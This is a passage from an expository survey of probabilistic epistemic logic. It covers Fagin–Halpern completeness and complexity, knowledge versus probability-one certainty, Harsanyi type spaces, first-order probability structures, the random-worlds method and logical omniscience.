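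Fagin and Halpern's completeness theorem covers every selection from the five conditions. Adding the matching axioms to the basic system gives a sound and complete system for the models that meet the selected conditions. Without measurability, the inclusion-exclusion inequalities replace additivity. If the selection includes neither consistency nor state-determined probability, the system contains the S5 principles and the laws of probability but no axiom relating an agent's knowledge to her weights.

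The proof combines the earlier constructions for knowledge and for weights. Given a consistent formula, the worlds are the consistent ways of accepting or rejecting each of its subformulas. An agent can't distinguish two worlds if she knows the same formulas in both. At each world, the accepted inequalities form a linear system whose unknowns are the probabilities of the worlds. Consistency guarantees a solution, which serves as the agent's measure at that world. The optional conditions need extra care, for example to make an agent's measure the same throughout a sample space.

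The construction also limits the size of the model. A formula with m subformulas that is satisfiable in a measurable model is satisfiable in one with at most 2^m worlds. Without measurability, the bound is m·2^m. An algorithm can therefore decide satisfiability by trying finitely many arrangements of worlds and solving a finite set of linear inequalities for each. Some formulas do need exponentially large models, because a short formula about what agents know about each other can force a tree of worlds that branches at every level.

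How hard the problem is depends on the conditions:

| Conditions | Agents | Satisfiability |
|---|---|---|
| consistency, but neither uniformity nor state-determined probability | any number | complete for exponential time |
| consistency, with uniformity or state-determined probability | two or more | complete for polynomial space |
| consistency, with uniformity or state-determined probability | one | NP-complete |
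| no consistency | any number | complete for polynomial space |

An algorithm runs in polynomial space if the memory it needs grows at most polynomially with the length of the formula, though its running time may be exponential. Every problem that can be solved in polynomial space can also be solved in exponential time, and most computer scientists believe that some problems solvable in exponential time cannot be solved in polynomial space.

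Consistency, the most natural of the five conditions, leads to the hardest case because it keeps every sample space within the set of worlds that the agent can't rule out. Anything she knows is then true at every world we can reach by moving from sample space to sample space, in any number of moves. A short formula can therefore use K_i to state the rules of a computation for all these worlds at once, and use weights to lead from each stage to the next. Without consistency, K_i can't do this, because the first move may already leave the set of worlds she can't rule out. Uniformity prevents moves to new sample spaces, since an agent's measure doesn't change within her own sample space. For a single agent, both conditions together make the nesting nearly useless, and a polynomial number of worlds is enough.

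### The case for knowledge as probability one

Many economists and game theorists dispense with K_i and say that agent i knows φ when w_i(φ) = 1, which makes the consistency axiom true by definition. They have a good argument for this. An agent who chooses the action with the highest expected payoff ignores events of probability 0, so no single bet can reveal whether she knows φ or only gives it probability 1. A separate notion of knowledge therefore seems unnecessary.

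Knowledge and certainty also obey nearly the same laws. Halpern writes Cert(φ) for w(φ) = 1 and starts with an agent who has one fixed probability measure on a countable set of worlds. Since the measure doesn't vary, Cert(φ) is true at all worlds or at none, so if she is certain of φ, she is certain that she is certain, and if she isn't, she is certain that she isn't. She is never certain of a contradiction. These principles, together with closure under implication, make up the system KD45, which many logicians consider the right logic for belief, and Halpern proved that it is complete for certainty. KD45 lacks the S5 principle that whatever the agent knows is true.

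An agent can be certain of something false, but with probability 1 she has no false certainties. If she is certain of a formula, the set of worlds where it is false has probability 0. There are only countably many formulas, so the union of these sets also has probability 0. If every world has positive probability, she can't have any false certainties, and Halpern showed that certainty then satisfies exactly the S5 principles.

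In models that allow an agent to be certain of something false, she can't detect the error. Halpern proved that a formula is a theorem of S5 exactly when the agent is certain, in every such model, of the formula obtained by replacing knowledge with certainty. She is therefore certain that everything she is certain of is true.

The approach also does not commit a modeller to S5 or KD45. If the measure may vary from world to world, we can say that world s "sees" world t when the measure at s gives t positive probability. This relation takes the place of "can't rule out". If every world sees itself, whatever an agent is certain of is true. If s sees u whenever s sees t and t sees u, then an agent who is certain of something is certain of being certain of it. Halpern recovers most of the standard logics of knowledge in this way.

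Keeping both notions also has a price. Suppose that knowledge satisfies S5, belief satisfies KD45, and knowledge implies belief. Suppose also that an agent who believes something believes that she knows it, which sounds reasonable for a firm belief. *Should Knowledge Entail Belief* shows that there is then no difference between belief and knowledge. The derivation is short:

1. The agent believes φ, so she believes that she knows φ.
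2. If she didn't know φ, she would know that she didn't know it, by S5.
3. She would then believe that she didn't know it, because knowledge implies belief.
4. Now she would believe both that she knows φ and that she doesn't, which KD45 forbids. So she knows φ.

A modeller who wants to allow false beliefs must give up one of the assumptions. The paper suggests that the one to give up may be the principle that knowledge implies belief, although it has usually seemed the least controversial. If belief means probability 1, that principle is the consistency axiom. A modeller who keeps consistency, as most do, has to accept that agents can be certain of something without being certain that they know it.

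### Type spaces and a language of thresholds

The economist John Harsanyi introduced the standard models for the probability-one view in 1967 and 1968, for games in which the players have different information. In a type space, each state specifies the facts relevant to the game, such as the payoffs, and a type for each player. A type is a probability measure on the states. Since the states include the other players' types, a player's type determines what she thinks about the facts, what she thinks the others think, and so on. If we replace each measure by its support (roughly, the set of states to which it gives positive probability), we get the usual kind of model for knowledge or certainty.

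In 1995 the game theorist Robert Aumann proposed axioms for type spaces. His language has one kind of probability statement, "player i gives φ probability at least α", where α is a fraction between 0 and 1, and it has no sums of probabilities. In *Probability Logic for Type Spaces* (2001), Heifetz and Mongin showed that Aumann's axioms are incomplete. The axioms let us add lower bounds, so if "rain and wind" has probability at least α and "rain without wind" at least β, then rain has probability at least α + β. They don't let us add upper bounds in the same way.

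The proof uses a model with slightly defective probabilities. Let ε be an infinitesimal, a positive quantity smaller than every positive fraction.

| State | Rain | Wind | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | true | true | 1/3 + ε |
| b | true | false | 1/3 − ε |
| c | false | false | 1/3 + ε |

The total is 1 + ε instead of 1. In Aumann's language, "at most 1/3" abbreviates "the negation has at least 2/3". The negation of "rain and wind" has weight 2/3 here, from b and c, so "rain and wind" counts as having at most 1/3. "Rain without wind" has less than 1/3, and rain has 2/3. No real probability measure could satisfy all of this, because the two parts of rain would add up to less than 2/3. But Aumann's axioms mention only ordinary fractions, so the surplus ε makes none of them false in the model, and they can't be used to refute this combination of claims.

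Heifetz and Mongin closed the gap with a stronger rule of inference. If two lists of formulas always contain the same number of true formulas, the probabilities on each list have the same sum, because each sum is the expected number of true formulas on that list. Lower bounds for every formula on one list and upper bounds for all but one on the other therefore give a lower bound for the remaining formula. In the example, one list contains only "rain", and the other contains "rain and wind" and "rain without wind". If the probability of rain is at least 2/3 and that of "rain and wind" is at most 1/3, the rule gives a probability of at least 1/3 for "rain without wind", which contradicts the claim that its probability is lower.

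A counting condition of this kind first appeared in work on a question from Bruno de Finetti, who asked whether a few simple requirements on the relation "at least as likely as" guarantee that some probability measure agrees with it. In 1959, Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg found a counterexample and the missing condition, which counts truths on two lists in much the same way.

With the new rule, the system is complete for type spaces, though not strongly complete. Heifetz and Mongin then added introspection axioms: a player who gives φ probability at least α is certain that she does, and a player who doesn't is certain that she doesn't. These axioms are the uniformity axiom restricted to single thresholds. The resulting system is complete for Harsanyi type spaces, in which every player is certain of her own type.

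Heifetz and Mongin object to Fagin and Halpern's richer language because it makes people assess sums of weights directly, which amounts to asking them for the expected values of gambles. Their own language can express only how likely particular statements are. This is closer to what people can report, but it excludes some ordinary comparisons. No formula in their language expresses "rain is at least as likely as snow", since a finite combination of fixed thresholds can only approximate it. Their language also can't express "given wind, rain is more likely than not", which Fagin and Halpern can write as 2w(rain ∧ wind) > w(wind). Heifetz and Mongin's proof system is no simpler either, because additivity is a single equation in the richer language but needs the counting rule in theirs.

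*Complete Deductive Systems for Probability Logic with Application to Harsanyi Type Spaces* later brought knowledge operators back into this tradition by adding them to the language of thresholds.

### Lotteries

Jan van Eijck and his co-authors kept the relation "can't rule out" but used it to determine the probabilities. In the version in *Implementation of Model Checking for EPL* (2013), each agent has a lottery that gives every world a positive fraction. To find her probabilities at a world, we take the worlds she can't rule out there and rescale their fractions to add up to 1.

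For example, urn U contains one black marble and two white ones, and urn V contains one of each. Agent a secretly picks an urn, and agent b secretly draws a marble from it. Agent c sees nothing. All three use this lottery:

| World | U, black | U, white | V, black | V, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Agent c's probability that the marble is black is 1/6 + 1/4 = 5/12. Agent a knows the urn, so she gives black 1/3 if it is U and 1/2 if it is V. If the marble is black, agent b has two worlds left, with fractions 1/6 and 1/4, and his probability for urn U is 2/5. (The worked example in the software report puts it at 1/2, which would require b to have a lottery of his own.)

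Since every fraction is positive, an event has probability 1 exactly when it is true at every world the agent can't rule out. An agent therefore knows φ exactly when it assigns φ probability 1, so a program that checks formulas in these models can translate each K_i φ into w_i(φ) = 1. All the optional conditions hold except objectivity.

The model is convenient, but it misrepresents two kinds of agent. The first doesn't know whether her coin is fair or biased and has no probability for either possibility. State-determined probability requires her to have one. If she splits her belief equally between the two coins, her probability for heads is 5/12, and her uncertainty about the coin no longer shows up as an interval. The second is certain of something false. Suppose Ann is sure that the dealer is honest when he is in fact cheating. The model must still give the actual world positive probability,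 so her probability that he is honest is below 1. Type spaces can represent Ann, since her type may give the actual state probability 0, but then it is odd to say that she "knows" the dealer is honest.

### An event of probability one that nobody knows

Someone draws a number uniformly at random from the interval between 0 and 1 and shows it to nobody. Let φ mean "the number isn't 1/2". Any single number has probability 0, so w(φ) = 1 at every state. If the agent can't rule out any number, then, as with the endless run of coin tosses, she is certain of φ but doesn't know it. If the number is 1/2, she is certain of something false.

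Defenders of the probability-one view could respond by removing worlds of probability 0. For a single agent in a finite or countable model, this is harmless because the remaining worlds have total probability 1. Here every world has probability 0, so this would remove them all.

It is not enough to require only that the actual state always lies in the support of the agent's measure, so that every interval around it has positive probability. The state 1/2 meets this weaker requirement, and φ is still false there. Heifetz and Mongin credit this counterexample to Martin Meier. They knew of no general condition on type spaces that matches the principle that certainties are true.

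The distinction between knowing φ and assigning it probability 1 does not depend on infinite models. By the small-model theorem, every satisfiable formula of the logic has a finite model, including "w(φ) = 1 and not K φ". In one such model, φ is false at only one world, which has probability 0. If we delete that world to simplify the model, the formula becomes false.

With more than one agent, such worlds can affect what people do. Elchanan Ben-Porath showed in 1997 that the difference between knowledge and certainty is crucial for justifying backward induction, which solves a game by reasoning from the last move to the first. Suppose Ann gives probability 0 to Bob's making a reckless opening move. If she knows that he won't make it, she doesn't need to consider any world in which he does. If she is only certain, she still considers such a world possible, and Bob can make the move. Ann would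 then need a new opinion of Bob, which she can't get by conditioning because that would mean dividing by 0. Whether the reckless move is worth making may depend on what Bob expects her new opinion to be.

In a finite model where each agent gives positive probability to every world she can't rule out, K_i adds nothing to w_i, and the lottery models are simpler. When agents may be certain of something false, or may have to respond to an event of probability 0, the modeller needs both operators. Having a separate K_i requires a few more axioms and, if consistency is the only condition relating it to probability, makes the satisfiability problem harder.

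## Probability over objects or over possible worlds

The logics so far build their formulas from basic propositions such as "rain". They cannot mention an object or use "all", "some" or "most". First-order logic adds names such as Tweety, predicates such as Bird(x), and the quantifiers ∀ ("for every") and ∃ ("there exists"). When we add probability to it, we have to decide what to spread the probability over. Take two sentences:

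- More than 90 per cent of birds fly.
- Tweety probably flies.

Suppose we assign probabilities to the objects, so that each bird has some chance of being drawn at random. The sentence about birds then means that a randomly drawn bird flies with probability above 0.9. But "Tweety flies" can only have probability 0 or 1, because its truth doesn't depend on which bird we draw.

Gaifman and Nilsson instead put probability on possible worlds. "Tweety flies" can then have weight 0.95, but the statistic has no obvious translation. The weight of "all birds fly" can't express it. If a reasoner knows that penguins exist, "all birds fly" is false in every world she considers, so its weight is 0 however many birds fly.

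### Why weights on worlds miss the statistic

*On Probability Distributions Over Possible Worlds* (Bacchus 2013), written in the late 1980s, examines the possible repairs. The problem arises even for someone who doesn't know about penguins, because anyone who gives probability above 0.1 to the existence of at least one flightless bird must give "all birds fly" a probability below 0.9.

Another repair uses conditional weights, where w(φ | ψ) is w(φ ∧ ψ)/w(ψ). We could require w(Fly(t) | Bird(t)) > 0.9 for every name t in the language. But this applies a statistic about a random bird to every named bird, so it fails as soon as we have a name, say Olive, for a bird that we believe to be an ostrich. Adding facts about ostriches doesn't help, because the weight of "Olive flies" given only that Olive is a bird is still low.

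Hector Geffner and Judea Pearl had used requirements of this kind to give a meaning to defaults, which are rules with exceptions such as "birds fly". For every name t, the weight of Fly(t) given Bird(t) is close to 1, and so is the weight of ¬Fly(t) given Penguin(t). All penguins are birds. Bacchus showed that w(Penguin(t)) can then be at most about 1/2 for any t. In fact the limit is much lower. If both conditional weights are at least 1 − ε, then "t is a flightless bird" has weight at most ε, and also at least (1 − ε)w(Penguin(t)), so

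w(Penguin(t)) ≤ ε/(1 − ε).

With ε = 0.01, anyone who accepts these defaults can be at most about 1 per cent confident that a named animal at the zoo is a penguin. Bacchus also concluded that such a person must doubt that penguins exist, but this doesn't follow. A thousand animals can each have a small chance of being a penguin even when it is certain that one of them is.

These arguments show that we need probabilities over objects, but we still need probabilities over worlds as well. Someone deciding whether to leave Tweety's cage open needs a degree of belief about Tweety, and a distribution over objects can only assign 0 or 1 to a statement about him. *Probabilities of the Third Type* (2022) reports that Carnap had already distinguished probability as a measure on complete descriptions of the world from probability as a proportion of objects.

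### Halpern's three kinds of structure

Halpern (1989), in *An Analysis of First-Order Logics of Probability*, built a logic for each notion and a third that combines them. All three languages have variables x, y, … for objects and separate variables r, s, … for real numbers. They allow quantifiers over both kinds of variable and include addition, multiplication and comparison of numbers.

A type 1 structure consists of a domain D of objects, an interpretation of the names and predicates, and a probability distribution on D. The term w_x(φ) is the total probability of the objects that make φ true when x stands for them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a vase contains five black marbles and four white ones, all equally likely, so w_x(Black(x)) = 5/9. For two draws we multiply the probabilities, as if we put the first marble back. The probability of black and then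 white is

w_{x,y}(Black(x) ∧ ¬Black(y)) = 5/9 × 4/9 = 20/81.

The statistic about birds is w_x(Fly(x) | Bird(x)) > 0.9, which abbreviates w_x(Fly(x) ∧ Bird(x)) > 0.9 · w_x(Bird(x)).

The subscript shows which variable we draw at random. If everyone is equally likely to be drawn, w_x(Knows(x, y)) is the share of people who know y, and w_y(Knows(x, y)) is the share of people whom x knows. The formula ∃y(w_x(Knows(x, y)) ≥ 1/2) means that there is one particular person whom at least half of all people know. The formula w_x(∃y Knows(x, y)) ≥ 1/2 means only that at least half of all people know somebody. We can also nest these terms, writing "most people know most people" as w_x(w_y(Knows(x, y)) > 1/2) > 1/2.

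The objects need not be equally likely. On a countably infinite domain they cannot be, because equal probabilities would not add up to 1. Unequal probabilities can also represent a draw in stages. Suppose one urn holds a single black ball and another holds one black ball and three white ones. We choose an urn by tossing a fair coin and then draw a ball from it at random. The ball in the first urn has probability 1/2 and the others have 1/8 each, so w_x(Black(x)) = 5/8. If all five balls were equally likely, the value would be 2/5.

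A reviewer of the journal version, *An analysis of first-order logics of probability* (1990), found it unnatural to assign probabilities to individuals and suggested instead counting pairs of an urn and a ball from that urn. These two urns give five such pairs, two of them with a black ball, so the probability is again 2/5. The suggestion therefore works only when the urns hold equally many balls.

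A type 2 structure has a domain D, a set of worlds, and a probability distribution on the worlds. Every world has the same objects, but predicates and names may apply to different objects in different worlds. The term w(φ) is the weight of the worlds where φ is true, as in the propositional logic. Speranski and Grefenshtein point out that nesting these terms adds little, because the distribution is the same at every world.

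Quantifiers inside and outside w give different statements. In a lottery with three tickets, one of which wins, let there be three equally likely worlds. Then:

- ∀x(w(Wins(x)) = 1/3) is true, because each ticket wins in one world.
- w(∃x Wins(x)) = 1 is true, because some ticket wins in every world.
- ∃x(w(Wins(x)) = 1) is false, because no ticket wins in every world.

In ordinary first-order logic, whatever is true of every object is true of any object we can name, but this inference can fail for probabilities over possible worlds. For example, if c names whichever ticket wins, then w(Wins(c)) = 1, even though every ticket has weight 1/3 of winning. The inference is safe if the name is rigid, meaning that it refers to the same object in every world.

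Friedman, Halpern and Koller, in *First-Order Conditional Logic Revisited*, found the same division in logics of "typically", which replace probabilities with an ordering of worlds from more to less normal. If the name Tweety is rigid and we write "birds typically fly" as a belief about each individual bird, that belief contradicts the belief that Tweety is a flightless bird. The two beliefs are consistent if the name isn't rigid. Friedman, Halpern and Koller suggest treating "birds typically fly" as a statement about the class of birds instead, as in type 1.

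A type 3 structure has a distribution on the objects and another on the worlds, so its language contains both w_x and w. It can express "Tweety is more likely to fly than a random bird":

w(Fly(Tweety)) > w_x(Fly(x) | Bird(x)).

The left side is the same at every world, but the right side can vary. If w(Fly(Tweety)) = 0.7 and the share of flying birds is 0.9 in some worlds and 0.5 in others, the formula is true only in the worlds where the share is 0.5. We can also assign a probability to a statistical claim. *Probabilities of the Third Type* gives the example that there is at least a 10 per cent chance that more than 60 per cent of the population will have been ill by the end of the year. In Halpern's notation this is w(w_x(Ill(x)) > 0.6) ≥ 0.1.

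Both logics are so expressive that, as Halpern showed, neither has a complete axiom system in general. Bacchus, however, obtained complete axioms for a related logic by allowing probabilities to take values in fields other than the real numbers.

### Being unsure of a statistic

In a type 3 structure, the distribution on objects is the same at every world. We can still be unsure how many people will fall ill, because different people are ill in different worlds. But we can't represent uncertainty this way when the objects' properties are not in doubt.

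Suppose a vase contains one black marble and one white marble, both in plain view, and a machine picks one of them, which we call a. The machine is either fair or picks black with probability 3/4, and Ann thinks these two possibilities are equally likely. The same marble is black in every world. If every world also had the same distribution on the marbles, w_x(Black(x)) would have the same value in every world, and Ann would be certain of that value. To represent her uncertainty, we have to let the distribution on objects vary between worlds.

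| Machine | Marble a | w_x(Black(x)) | Weight of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| fair | black | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| fair | white | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| biased | black | 3/4 | 3/8 |
| biased | white | 3/4 | 1/8 |

The definition of a structure doesn't require the weights in the last column. Ann could believe that the biased machine will pick white, and no law of probability would stop her. The requirement that rules this out is a form of Miller's principle, which says that if you condition on the statistic's being r, your degree of belief should be r:

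for every number r, w(φ(a) | w_x(φ(x)) = r) = r.

This version conditions on a chance in the world, whereas the version in the theory of one agent's beliefs conditions on the agent's own probability. In the table, the biased machine's two worlds have a total weight of 1/2, and a is black in 3/4 of that weight. Ann's overall degree of belief that a is black is 1/4 + 3/8 = 5/8.

Halpern proved that when there is only one distribution on objects and every symbol in φ(a) except the name a is rigid, the principle is equivalent to w(φ(a)) = w_x(φ(x)). The statistic then has the same value in every world, say 0.9, so conditioning on "the statistic is 0.9" changes nothing. For any other r, the conditioning event has weight 0, and the equation, multiplied out to avoid division, becomes 0 = 0. In Ann's case the principle holds at every world, but the simpler equation holds at none, since 5/8 is neither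 1/2 nor 3/4.

Miller's principle can't hold for every name. If Ann knows that Tweety is a penguin, she should give "Tweety flies" a weight near 0 even if she is sure that 90 per cent of birds fly. The principle works for individuals she has no other relevant information about, so we need an account of which information is relevant.

### Counting worlds

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach had proposed such an account in terms of reference classes. To find the probability that an individual has some property, we look for the narrowest class that contains the individual and for which we have suitable statistics, and use the property's frequency in that class. If a doctor knows that her patient Eric has jaundice and that 80 per cent of patients with jaundice have hepatitis, she should give "Eric has hepatitis" a probability of 0.8.

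Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues (1996), in *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief*, found this advice sound in simple cases but hard to turn into a general rule. For example, the class made up of Eric and all the jaundiced patients without hepatitis contains Eric, is narrower than the class of jaundiced patients, and has almost no members with hepatitis. By Reichenbach's rule, Eric almost certainly doesn't have hepatitis. Philosophers who developed the approach, such as Henry Kyburg and John Pollock, banned classes formed with "or", such as this one. But some of these classes are useful, as when a doctor knows only that 2 per cent of babies from one population or the other have Tay-Sachs disease.

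The random-worlds method of Bacchus, Grove, Halpern and Koller doesn't look for a class. It takes everything that the doctor knows, called the knowledge base, and counts the worlds in which all of it is true. The procedure is:

1. Fix a finite vocabulary of names and predicates and a domain of N objects.
2. List every way of interpreting the vocabulary over these objects, and treat all these worlds as equally likely.
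3. Discard the worlds where the knowledge base is false.
4. The degree of belief in φ is the fraction of the remaining worlds where φ is true.
5. Take the limit of this fraction as N grows, since we usually know only that the domain is large.

Step 2 applies the principle of indifference, because someone whose knowledge is all in the knowledge base has no reason to favour one world over another. *Generating New Beliefs From Old* (2013) treats such a set of worlds as a special case of Halpern's type 3 structures in which objects are equally likely.

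The statistics have to be approximate. If exactly 80 per cent of patients with jaundice have hepatitis, then the number of patients with jaundice must be a multiple of five, which the statistic is not meant to imply. We therefore require only that the proportion be within a small tolerance τ of 0.8, and let τ shrink to 0 after taking the limit in the domain size N. Taking the limits in the opposite order would bring back the exact statement. "Birds typically fly" means that the proportion of birds that fly is approximately 1, so the same language can express both defaults and statistics.

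The conditional proportion also can't be an abbreviation here, though it was one in type 1. If penguins make up almost none of the animals, multiplying out "almost no penguins fly" gives the claim that the share of animals that are flying penguins is approximately 0, which is true even if every penguin flies. The method therefore compares the conditional proportion itself with 0.

With a vocabulary of "jaundice", "hepatitis" and the name Eric, each of N people is of one of four kinds, and Eric can be any of the N people, so there are N · 4^N worlds. For N = 10 this is more than ten million, but we can find the fraction in which Eric has hepatitis without counting them. We sort the worlds into groups, so that the worlds in a group differ only in whom the name Eric refers to. Suppose that in one group five people have jaundice and four of these have hepatitis. The knowledge base says that Eric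 has jaundice, so the name can refer to any of those five people, and in four of the five worlds he has hepatitis. The fraction is within τ of 0.8 in every group, and therefore overall, so the limit as τ goes to 0 is 0.8.

The argument works whatever else the doctor knows, provided that none of it mentions Eric. She may know that at most 5 per cent of people have hepatitis, that almost all patients with both jaundice and fever have it, or that another patient, Tom, has it. Each of these facts has the same truth value in every world of a group, so adding them removes whole groups and leaves the answer at 0.8. Adding the fact that hepatitis is rare in the class made of Eric and the jaundiced patients without hepatitis removes almost no worlds, because this is already true in almost every large world where the knowledge base is true.

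If the doctor learns that Eric is also tall, the argument no longer applies directly, because she has no figure for tall patients with jaundice. Bacchus and colleagues proved that the answer is still 0.8. In almost all large worlds, the tall patients have hepatitis about as often as the others, since nothing in the knowledge base connects height with hepatitis. Their theorem requires a smallest class for which there are statistics, with every other such class either containing it or not overlapping it. For example, if 90 per cent of penguins swim, but only 5 per cent of birds and 1 per cent of sparrows, and Opus is a black penguin with a large nose, the method gives a degree of belief of 0.9 that Opus swims. The theorem also supports the conclusion that a yellow penguin doesn't fly but is warm-blooded like other birds and easy to see like other yellow things. Several earlier systems of default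 reasoning couldn't reach all of these conclusions.

### When reference classes compete

Often no reference class is clearly the right one. Suppose that between 70 and 80 per cent of birds chirp, and that all we know about magpies is that between 0 and 99 per cent of them chirp. Tweety is a magpie. The narrowest class, magpies, gives a nearly useless interval for the probability that Tweety chirps, while the random-worlds method gives a value between 0.7 and 0.8. Suppose instead that 90 per cent of birds chirp but only 20 per cent of moody magpies do. A reference-class theory would ignore the moody magpies, because we don't know that Tweety is moody. Random worlds gives a value below 0.9, because Tweety might be moody.

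The best-known puzzle of this kind is about Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Let α be the proportion of pacifists among Quakers and β the proportion among Republicans, and suppose that Nixon is the only person in both classes. Kyburg's system returns the interval from 0 to 1 in such cases. Random worlds gives

αβ / (αβ + (1 − α)(1 − β)).

We can see why by counting. Suppose there are ten Quakers, including Nixon, and eight of them are pacifists. If Nixon is a pacifist, we choose the other seven from the nine remaining Quakers, which we can do in 36 ways. If he isn't, we choose all eight from those nine, which we can do in 9 ways. Suppose there are also ten Republicans, including Nixon, and eight of them are pacifists, which gives the same two counts. Nixon is a pacifist in 36 × 36 = 1,296 of the arrangements and not in 9 × 9 = 81, so the degree of belief that he is a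 pacifist is 1,296/1,377, or about 0.94.

This is the same calculation as in Dempster's rule of combination, where two agreeing witnesses also give stronger support than one. If β = 1/2, the Republicans make no difference, and the answer is α.

Conflicting defaults give no answer. If Quakers are typically pacifists and Republicans typically aren't, the proportion of pacifists is near 1 among Quakers (α) and near 0 among Republicans (β), each within its own tolerance. The odds that Nixon, who is both, is a pacifist are then roughly the Republican tolerance divided by the Quaker tolerance. This ratio can approach any value as both tolerances shrink, so the limit doesn't exist. Bacchus and colleagues regard this as informative because it shows that the knowledge base doesn't specify which default is stronger. Someone who considers them equally strong can use the same tolerance for both, and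 the answer becomes 1/2.

This reply seems right for conflicting defaults. Other limits fail to exist for less interesting reasons. If a knowledge base includes the statement that there are exactly seven objects, it is false in every larger world, so the method can't let the number of objects N go to infinity, but it can count the worlds with seven objects instead.

### Why the default answer is one half

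In the Nixon formula, a proportion of 1/2 is neutral, and anything lower counts as evidence against the conclusion. This gives odd results for rare conditions. Suppose Fred has high cholesterol and smokes heavily, and that 15 per cent of people with high cholesterol and 9 per cent of heavy smokers get heart disease. If few people belong to both classes, the formula gives Fred a probability of heart disease of 0.0135/0.787, or less than 2 per cent, which is lower than the proportion for either class.

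The missing information is how common heart disease is overall. If 3 per cent of the population get it, both facts about Fred are evidence for it. If the two risk factors are also independent among people with the disease and among people without it, Bayes' rule gives him a 36 per cent chance. Bacchus and colleagues mention a rule of Shastri's that uses the frequency in the whole population. If a doctor leaves that figure out of the knowledge base, the answer implicitly uses 1/2 instead.

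The 1/2 comes from the counting. With 100 objects and one predicate, there are over three thousand times as many worlds where the predicate is true of 50 objects as worlds where it is true of 30. In general, suppose the vocabulary contains only names and one-place predicates, which sort the objects into finitely many kinds with proportions p₁, p₂, …. The number of worlds with these proportions grows like e^(NH), where

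H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

is the entropy. For large N, almost all the worlds that satisfy the knowledge base have proportions close to those of maximum entropy. Grove, Halpern and Koller worked out this connection in *Random Worlds and Maximum Entropy*, and it gives the rule that Nilsson had suggested a justification by counting.

For example, suppose that 10 per cent of animals are birds, 20 per cent of birds are black, and we know nothing about the colour of other animals. The method treats half of those other animals as black, so the resulting degree of belief that some animal Clyde is black is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.47. *A Logic for Default Reasoning About Probabilities* (2013) proposes a more cautious method, which makes no default assumptions about the statistics and chooses the beliefs about an individual that most closely resemble them. The share of black animals could be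 anything from 0.02 to 0.92, so this method would give that whole interval for the degree of belief that Clyde is black.

The most serious objection to the random-worlds method is that its answers can depend on the choice of vocabulary. If "white" is the only predicate and we know nothing, the probability that an object is white is 1/2. If we divide "not white" into "red" and "blue", the probability becomes 1/3, although we have learned nothing about the object.

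One reply is that every useful method depends on its vocabulary in this way. Halpern and Koller's *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference* defines independence from the vocabulary precisely and shows that it is incompatible with drawing many standard default conclusions. Replacing single probabilities with intervals doesn't remove the conflict. Another reply is that the vocabulary carries information about how the reasoner divides up the world, as the choice of features does in machine learning. This reply is hard to accept when the division is arbitrary, and Bacchus and colleagues admit that nobody has worked out the guidance designers need.

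A more limited reply is more convincing. Suppose half of all birds fly, Tweety is a bird, and we know nothing about Opus. With the predicates "bird" and "flies", the probability that Opus is a bird is 1/2. With "bird" and "flying bird", it is 2/3, because the objects now fall into three equally common kinds: flying birds, other birds, and everything else. But the probability that Tweety flies is 1/2 in both vocabularies, because the grouping argument derives it from a statistic in the knowledge base without using the number of kinds. Opus's probability comes only from that number, so there is little reason to trust it.

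Random worlds also fails to learn from samples. If 90 per cent of a large sample of birds fly, it still gives probability 1/2 that a bird outside the sample flies, because it treats sampled and unsampled birds as unrelated populations. Carnap apparently lost enthusiasm for his own version of the method for this reason. The group's alternative, random propensities, assumes that each property has an unknown tendency to occur and that all values of this tendency are equally likely at first. This method does learn from samples, but too readily. From "all giraffes are tall" it concludes that almost everything is tall. Random worlds therefore works best when the knowledge base already contains the statistics. It doesn't explain how someone comes to accept them, or how beliefs change when an agent senses and acts.

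Finding degrees of belief by random worlds is harder than deciding validity in first-order logic, which no algorithm can do for every formula. The proofs use knowledge bases that make each world encode a computer's run, and Bacchus and colleagues reply that ordinary knowledge bases don't do this. Many expert systems, including medical ones, use only one-place predicates, such as those for symptoms and diseases, and for these the method often reduces to finding a distribution of maximum entropy. That problem is also hard in the worst case, but heuristic programs solve many practical instances. Maximum entropy probably doesn't apply to two-place predicates such as "x infected y", but the theorems about reference classes still do, so a doctor who knows how common hepatitis is among patients like Eric doesn't have to count worlds.

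## Agents who miss consequences of what they believe

All the logics so far describe a reasoner who never misses a consequence. Suppose Ann learns that 8,051 is the product of two primes. She knows how to multiply but hasn't looked for the primes. The laws of arithmetic hold in every world she can't rule out, so the smaller prime is 83 in all of them. By the definition of K_A, she already knows that it ends in 3. The same would hold if each prime had three hundred digits, even though ciphers have relied for decades on nobody being able to recover such primes from their product.

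The laws for weights are just as demanding. They don't let Ann give each of the possible last decimal digits of x (1, 3, 7 and 9) a probability of 1/4, as she probably would. Let m be a long propositional formula about the binary digits of x and y, expressing that x times y is 8,051 and that x is greater than 1 and at most y. Let d be the formula, about the same digits, that x ends in 3 in decimal. Only x = 83 and y = 97 make m true, so m is equivalent to "m and d". Equivalent formulas have equal weight, so if Ann gives m weight 1, she must also give d weight 1.

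Jaakko Hintikka pointed out the problem in 1962 and named it logical omniscience. In *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience*, Parikh (2007) gives an absurd instance in which anyone who knows the axioms of Peano arithmetic knows all its theorems.

Logical omniscience is harmless when an engineer describes a system from outside. If she says that a processor knows its message has arrived, she means that the message has arrived in every state compatible with the processor's memory, and the processor doesn't have to work anything out. Fagin and colleagues add that even a limited agent can be omniscient in a small model. If Alice considers only three worlds possible, she can check any formula in all three, so she knows every tautology, though she can't tell which of the things she knows are tautologies. Omniscience becomes a problem when an agent must act on what she knows and can't check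 all the worlds.

### Implicit and explicit belief

In *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (1984), Levesque distinguished an agent's explicit beliefs from her implicit beliefs, which include everything that follows from the explicit ones. Explicit beliefs are true in every situation she considers possible. A proposition may be true, false, both or neither in a situation. If "rain" is neither true nor false in a situation she considers possible, she doesn't explicitly believe "rain or not rain".

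Levesque's definition gives a fast test when the beliefs and the query are lists of clauses. The agent explicitly believes the query if each of its clauses contains a clause that she believes. For example, suppose she believes "rain or snow" and "no rain, or wet roads". She explicitly believes "rain or snow or hail", but not "snow or wet roads", which follows only by combining her two beliefs. Any query that passes the test follows from her beliefs in ordinary logic, but a query that fails may still follow with more reasoning.

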